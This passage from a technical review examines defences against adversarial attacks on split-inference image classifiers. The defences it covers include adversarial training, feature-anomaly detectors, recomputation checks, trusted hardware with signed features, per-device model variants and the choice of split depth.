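Rossolini and colleagues trained three networks this way on CIFAR-10, using untargeted universal patterns with a budget of 8/255. They then attacked the networks with edge-only patterns at 16/255, targeting each of the ten classes in turn. This table gives the accuracy averaged over the ten target classes. The last column shows the accuracy under a universal attack computed on the full network.

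| Network | No attack | 1/4 | 2/4 | 3/4 | 4/4 | Full network known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 83.28% | 55.5% | 39.6% | 33.0% | 26.0% | 27.3% |
| MobileNetV2 | 83.35% | 41.9% | 27.3% | 23.6% | 21.6% | 24.7% |
| VGG16 | 85% | 34.4% | 21.9% | 16.4% | 13.4% | 15.1% |

The networks were trained to resist perturbations of up to 8/255, but the attacker was allowed twice that, so the results don't show that adversarial training fails at 8/255. There are no results for normally trained networks on the same data, so it is also unclear how much adversarial training helped. It probably reduced accuracy on clean images, since a normally trained ResNet usually classifies more than 90% of CIFAR-10 images correctly.

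An attacker with only the first quarter of ResNet50 did much less damage than one with the whole backbone. This suggests that shallow cuts may limit the damage, but the test left out CosUAP-Edge, which was far stronger than the targeted attack at shallow cuts on ImageNet. At depth 1/4, ResNet50's accuracy ranged from 40.1% to 69.1% depending on the target class, and a real attacker would try to pick a class near the lower end.

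When the device held the whole backbone, the edge-only attack did slightly more damage on average than the attack that used the full network. Keeping only the classification head secret therefore gave these networks no measurable protection.

An operator can't expect to fix the problem by retraining only the cloud part, because late layers don't learn to correct abnormal early features. The operator would also have to retrain the edge part and send the new weights to every device, where an attacker could steal them too. The CIFAR-10 test covers this case, because the attacker computed the patterns on the adversarially trained layers.

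### Checking features when they arrive

A detector in the cloud doesn't require any change to the device. Yousefi and Debroy designed theirs for wireless links, where interference can make honest features look suspicious. The server records features during a period without attacks and trains a form of VAE on them. For each new set of features h, with reconstruction h_r, it then calculates four numbers:

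- the reconstruction error, ‖h − h_r‖₂²
- the latent shift, which is the distance between the compressed code and the code expected for normal features
- the median of the residuals R_i = |h_i − h_r,i|
- the median absolute deviation, median(|R_i − median(R)|), which measures how much the residuals vary

A one-class support vector machine learns from normal examples only and draws a boundary around the usual values of these numbers. The server flags anything outside it.

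The two medians make the detector less sensitive to interference, which tends to change a few features by a large amount. Suppose five residuals are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Their mean and median are both 3, and their median absolute deviation is 1. If interference changes the 5 to 500, the mean rises to 102, but the median and the median absolute deviation stay the same. An attack that changes most of the features would change all three.

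Yousefi and Debroy measure the detector's performance by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random attacked sample as more suspicious than a random clean one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. They report scores above 0.8 to 0.9 in many settings. The table gives examples for a strong version of the VAE attack described earlier, which mixes true features with recorded ones.

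| Network and layer | Moderate noise | Severe noise | Extreme noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19, layer 18 | Not tested | 0.994 | Not tested |
| VGG19, layer 20 | 0.815 | 0.555 | 0.465 |
| AlexNet, layer 3 | 0.916 | 0.953 | 0.705 |
| AlexNet, layer 10 | 0.770 | 0.567 | 0.527 |
| MobileNet, layer 20 | 0.838 | 0.819 | 0.619 |
| MobileNet, layer 50 | 0.945 | 0.926 | 0.914 |

Severe noise lowered VGG19's accuracy by only 0.57% but left the detector at layer 20 barely better than guessing. A link that is good enough for classification can therefore be too noisy for this detector.

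Yousefi and Debroy conclude that deeper cuts make detection harder because the forged features look more like real ones. The results for VGG19 and, less clearly, AlexNet support this, but those for MobileNet show the opposite. Some scores are also erratic. At layer 20 of VGG19 under severe noise, the score fell from 0.853 to 0.555 when the attack became stronger, although a larger change should be easier to detect.

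The detector takes between 6.5 and 46.9 milliseconds per sample on a server with a graphics card, which is fast enough for many systems. The test data is a bigger concern, because every attacked sample came from a VAE. The attacker's VAE copies features imperfectly, so the detector may partly be responding to the copying errors. Yousefi and Debroy did not test replayed genuine features or the features of a perturbed image, neither of which would contain these errors.

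### Telling attacks from faulty hardware

A failing chip can also corrupt features, and the operator would then need to repair the device instead of looking for an intruder. In *AI-based Classification of Intentional vs. Unintentional Corruptions in the Split Computing context*, Esposito, Magliano and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to distinguish the two causes. Its accuracy ranged from 75.91% to 93.91% on versions of ResNet50 with different bottlenecks. They assumed that all the features the network received were corrupted, so it could not detect whether corruption had occurred.

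*AI-Based Detection and Classification of Adversarial and Fault-Induced Threats…* (Esposito, Magliano and colleagues, 2026) added clean features as a third category. With a three-channel bottleneck, the classifier reached an F1-score (which counts both missed cases and false alarms) of 97.84% and added 31.07% to the number of operations. An older detector adapted to the same task added about 178% and reached only 84.58%.

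These two studies come closest to testing a detector against an edge-only attacker. The attacker has the edge weights and perturbs the image, and the genuine edge part computes the features. At each step, the attacker changes the image to increase ‖f_edge(x)‖, the length of the feature vector. Unlike an edge-only attacker, this one sends each attempt to the server and stops when the predicted label changes. It also computes a different perturbation for every image.

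The classifier was trained and tested on the same attack. CosUAP-Edge changes the direction of the features instead of their length, and the targeted attack makes them resemble those of a chosen class, so the classifier might miss both. An attacker with the edge part could also train a similar detector on a private copy and look for a pattern that avoids it. None of the detectors described here has results against a universal edge-only pattern.

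Even a low rate of false alarms could be a problem on a camera. With three channels, the classifier labelled 4.42% of clean samples as attacks, which would mean about 1,600 false alarms an hour at ten frames per second. Because a universal pattern appears in every frame, the server could ignore isolated alarms and respond only when most frames over several seconds look suspicious. However, a static scene that triggers one false alarm may trigger many in a row.

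Compression through a narrow bottleneck saves bandwidth but can remove information that the detector needs. With only one channel, the classifier misclassified 15.66% of clean samples as attacks and 13.06% of attacks as clean.

### Recomputing some of the device's work

*SHEATH*, by Asif, Kazmi and colleagues, studies networks split across several small devices, each running one layer, where some devices may be compromised. A trusted neighbouring device receives the same input as the suspect device, recomputes a few of its filters and compares the results. In the paper's simulation, results from uncompromised devices matched exactly, so any difference counted as an attack. Real devices with different chips may round numbers differently, so the check would need some tolerance.

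If the results differ, a small trained network estimates the remaining features from the recomputed ones. In one test, the neighbour recomputed five of 64 feature maps and estimated the other 59. This raised accuracy on handwritten digits from 12.51% to 97.55% when the attacker had added heavy random noise. When the attacker had reversed the signs of 95% of the features, accuracy rose from 4.23% to 97.36%.

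Recomputing one filter gave correct detection in 89.83% to 98.62% of cases, depending on the network, and recomputing three to ten filters was enough for 100%. These tests used random noise and reversed signs, not perturbations designed to evade the check. An attacker who knew which filters the neighbour recomputed could alter only the others, so the neighbour should choose them secretly.

The savings are modest, with detection taking 0.203 seconds, compared with 0.278 seconds for running a full copy of the suspect layer. Detection with recovery took 0.667 seconds. The savings would be smaller for an edge part with many layers. Each filter in the last layer takes all the outputs of the previous layer as input, so the checker would have to run nearly the whole edge part to recompute a single filter.

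In ordinary split inference, the server would also need the original image, which the system was designed not to send. The server could spot-check by asking for an occasional image, but if the attacker has perturbed that image, the server will recompute the same harmful features and find no difference. Asif and colleagues accept this limit, since their method assumes the input is trustworthy.

### Hiding the edge part and signing its output

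Another approach is to stop the attacker from reading the weights. Encrypting the model file helps against someone who copies the storage, but the device has to decrypt the file to use it, so an attacker may still be able to extract the weights in other ways.

A trusted execution environment, a part of the processor whose memory the device's other software cannot read, gives stronger protection. If the edge part runs there, an attacker who takes over the operating system still can't copy the weights or compute J_edge. The drawbacks are limited memory, slower computation and possible leaks through side channels. The protection also fails if the weights are public, or if another network's early layers are similar enough to the edge part for the attacker to compute a working pattern from them.

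Attestation lets the server check what software a device is running. The protected hardware measures the loaded program and signs the result with a key that never leaves the chip. The same hardware can sign each set of features, together with a fresh number n from the server, which prevents an attacker from replaying old features:

s = Sign(h, n), with h = f_edge(x).

The server accepts the features only if the signature matches. This blocks changes on the link and false features from other software on the device. However, the signature proves only which program computed the features, so it doesn't stop an attacker who adds a pattern δ to the picture x before it reaches the edge part. The protected hardware computes f_edge(x + δ) and signs the result correctly, and the server accepts it.

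In the two-feature network used earlier, adding (−0.05, +0.05) to the image (0.55, 0.50) gives (0.50, 0.55), which is also an ordinary image of class B. The perturbed image and a natural image with the same values both have the features (0.9, 1.2), so no detector could tell them apart. Real perturbed images usually differ from natural ones in ways a detector can look for, but a signature is equally valid for both.

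| Measure | Stealing the weights | Changing features on the link | Sending false features from the device | Perturbing the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypt the stored model | Harder | No effect | No effect | No direct effect |
| Encrypt and authenticate the link | No effect | Blocked | No effect | No effect |
| Run the edge part in protected hardware | Much harder | No effect | No effect by itself | No direct effect |
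| Sign the features in protected hardware | No effect | Blocked | Blocked | No effect |
| Sign the image at the sensor | No effect | No effect | No effect by itself | Blocks changes made after the sensor |

The entries assume that the protected hardware works as intended. Hiding the weights makes an adversarial perturbation harder to compute but has no direct effect on an image that has already been perturbed. Signing frames at the sensor would stop malicious software from altering them between the camera chip and the edge part of the network, but it would not protect against a patterned film over the lens or help an app that accepts pictures from strangers. There appears to be no published test of trusted hardware or attestation against an edge-only attack.

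### Giving each device a different model

Operators can also make stolen weights less useful against other devices. In *Model Exposure on One Device Endangers Others*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues propose VeilNN, which gives each user a differently altered version of the same network. It makes three kinds of change:

- It adds groups of artificial neurons whose effects cancel out. For example, two identical neurons with outgoing weights of 3 and −3 contribute nothing to the next layer.
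- It adds, splits and merges layers in ways that leave the network's output the same.
- It changes the weights themselves. A weight matrix can be written as W = UΣVᵀ, where U and V only rotate or reflect their input and Σ contains stretching factors. VeilNN randomly changes these factors for each device.

Changes that leave a model's output exactly the same can make the model harder to analyse, but they can't stop a perturbation from transferring, because two networks that compute the same function have the same gradients and make the same mistakes. The protection against transfer must therefore come from the changes to the weights, which also affect normal accuracy.

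Zhang, Chen and colleagues estimate the effect of those changes from the angle θ between the best attack directions on two devices. They state that the success rate on the second device is at most κ · cos θ, where κ depends on the task, and

cos θ = tr(Σ₁Σ₂) / √(tr(Σ₁²) · tr(Σ₂²)).

The trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. If every stretching factor changes by at most a fraction r, this cosine can't fall below (1 − r²)/(1 + r²). For changes of up to 10%, the cosine is at least 0.98, so small changes would hardly reduce the bound. Useful protection seems to need fairly large changes, which would violate the argument's assumption that changes are small.

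In experiments with VeilNN, attacks computed on one device failed on others 49.19% of the time, averaged over five attack methods at the recommended settings. The altered models lost an average of 3.29% accuracy. Retraining the network separately for each device protected it somewhat less, and 29.83% to 44.29% of attacks failed, depending on the perturbation budget, compared with 35.29% to 56.92% for VeilNN.

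Adversarial training scored 0% in that comparison because every device had the same network, so a perturbation that fooled one also fooled the others. Adversarial training can still make the initial attack harder. Networks with random internal changes stopped at most 5.19% of attacks, and only 0.78% when the attacker could try ten times.

The operator has to keep the original network secret, because attacks computed on it succeeded 80.03% of the time. An attacker who bought several devices might be able to estimate the original by comparing their versions of it. VeilNN rearranges the layers partly to make this comparison harder. The attacker could also look for a single pattern that works on all the purchased devices, which would probably transfer better to the rest.

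An older defence, *EI-MTD* (Qian, Shao and colleagues, 2020), trains several small networks to have different gradients, spreads them across devices, and randomly chooses which one answers each request. This improved accuracy under a strong transfer attack by about 43%. But the attacker in the study had no access to any network's weights, whereas someone who steals a device has the weights of at least one network.

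Both studies put a complete network on each device. In a split system, every version of the edge part has to produce features that the cloud part can use. If all the devices share one cloud part, their features must remain similar, which limits how different the versions can be. If each version has its own cloud part, the server has to store them all. For ResNet50 cut at depth 1/4, the remaining layers take about 100 MB per version at 32 bits per weight, so a thousand versions would need about 100 GB. The server also could no longer process frames from different cameras in one batch.

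The VeilNN tests also used perturbations made for individual images. Universal patterns transfer fairly well between separately trained networks, so these changes may weaken them less.

### Why privacy defences do not make a network robust

Many defences for split networks are meant to protect the user's data from the server. *A Taxonomy of Attacks and Defenses in Split Learning* (2025) lists encryption, secret sharing, added noise and methods that make features less closely related to the input. These defences assume the device is honest, but the edge-only attacker has compromised it.

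In *Split Happens* (2025), the client splits its features into shares for two servers, which jointly train the remaining layers without either seeing the features. The paper calls it "pointless" to consider a malicious client because the client owns the data. That is reasonable for its goal, but the servers would process a perturbed input exactly as they would a clean one. Hiding the features could also make it harder for the servers to run a detector.

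Adding noise to the features can hide details of the image, but it doesn't reverse an attack. In the two-feature network, where the answer depends on which feature is larger, the clean features are (1.2, 0.9) and the attacked features are (0.9, 1.2). If the device adds independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each feature, the clean image is misclassified about 2% of the time and the attack succeeds about 98% of the time. With a standard deviation of 0.3, those rates are 24% and 76%.

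A privacy defence chooses its noise to prevent reconstruction, but noise can also contribute to robustness if the defender uses it differently. In randomised smoothing, for example, the network, usually trained on noisy data, classifies many noisy copies of an input and the majority vote decides the class. The noise level determines how large a perturbation the vote can withstand.

Strong privacy protection can also reduce accuracy on the system's main task. *Towards Privacy-Preserving Split Learning* (2025) tests a defence against servers that try to infer sensitive details from the features. At its strongest setting, the defence often reduced the accuracy of both the model used to infer those details and the server's intended model to near chance. Rossolini and colleagues say that defences for split inference mostly protect confidentiality and do not aim to prevent evasion attacks.

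### Choosing where to cut

The defender has to trade off risks when choosing where to split the network. A deeper split gives someone who steals a device much more control over the network's outputs, but small direct changes to the features usually do less damage.

Resistance to small changes in the features is a weak reason to split the network at a deeper layer, because an attacker who can alter the features can usually replay another image's features instead, at any depth. If the device has trustworthy hardware, signing the features would block both attacks at any split point, so the defender would not need a deeper one for this purpose.

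Privacy is a better reason. *How Breakable Is Privacy* (2025) cites evidence that early features retain more of the input than later ones and are easier to turn back into an image.

For an operator worried about theft, a shallower cut mainly makes it harder for the attacker to choose which wrong answer the network gives. It does little to prevent errors in general, as the ImageNet results showed for most networks. A shallower cut is therefore useful for a gate that opens only for permitted vehicles, because one particular wrong answer lets an intruder in and most other errors keep the gate closed. It is much less useful for a traffic camera that has to recognise every vehicle.
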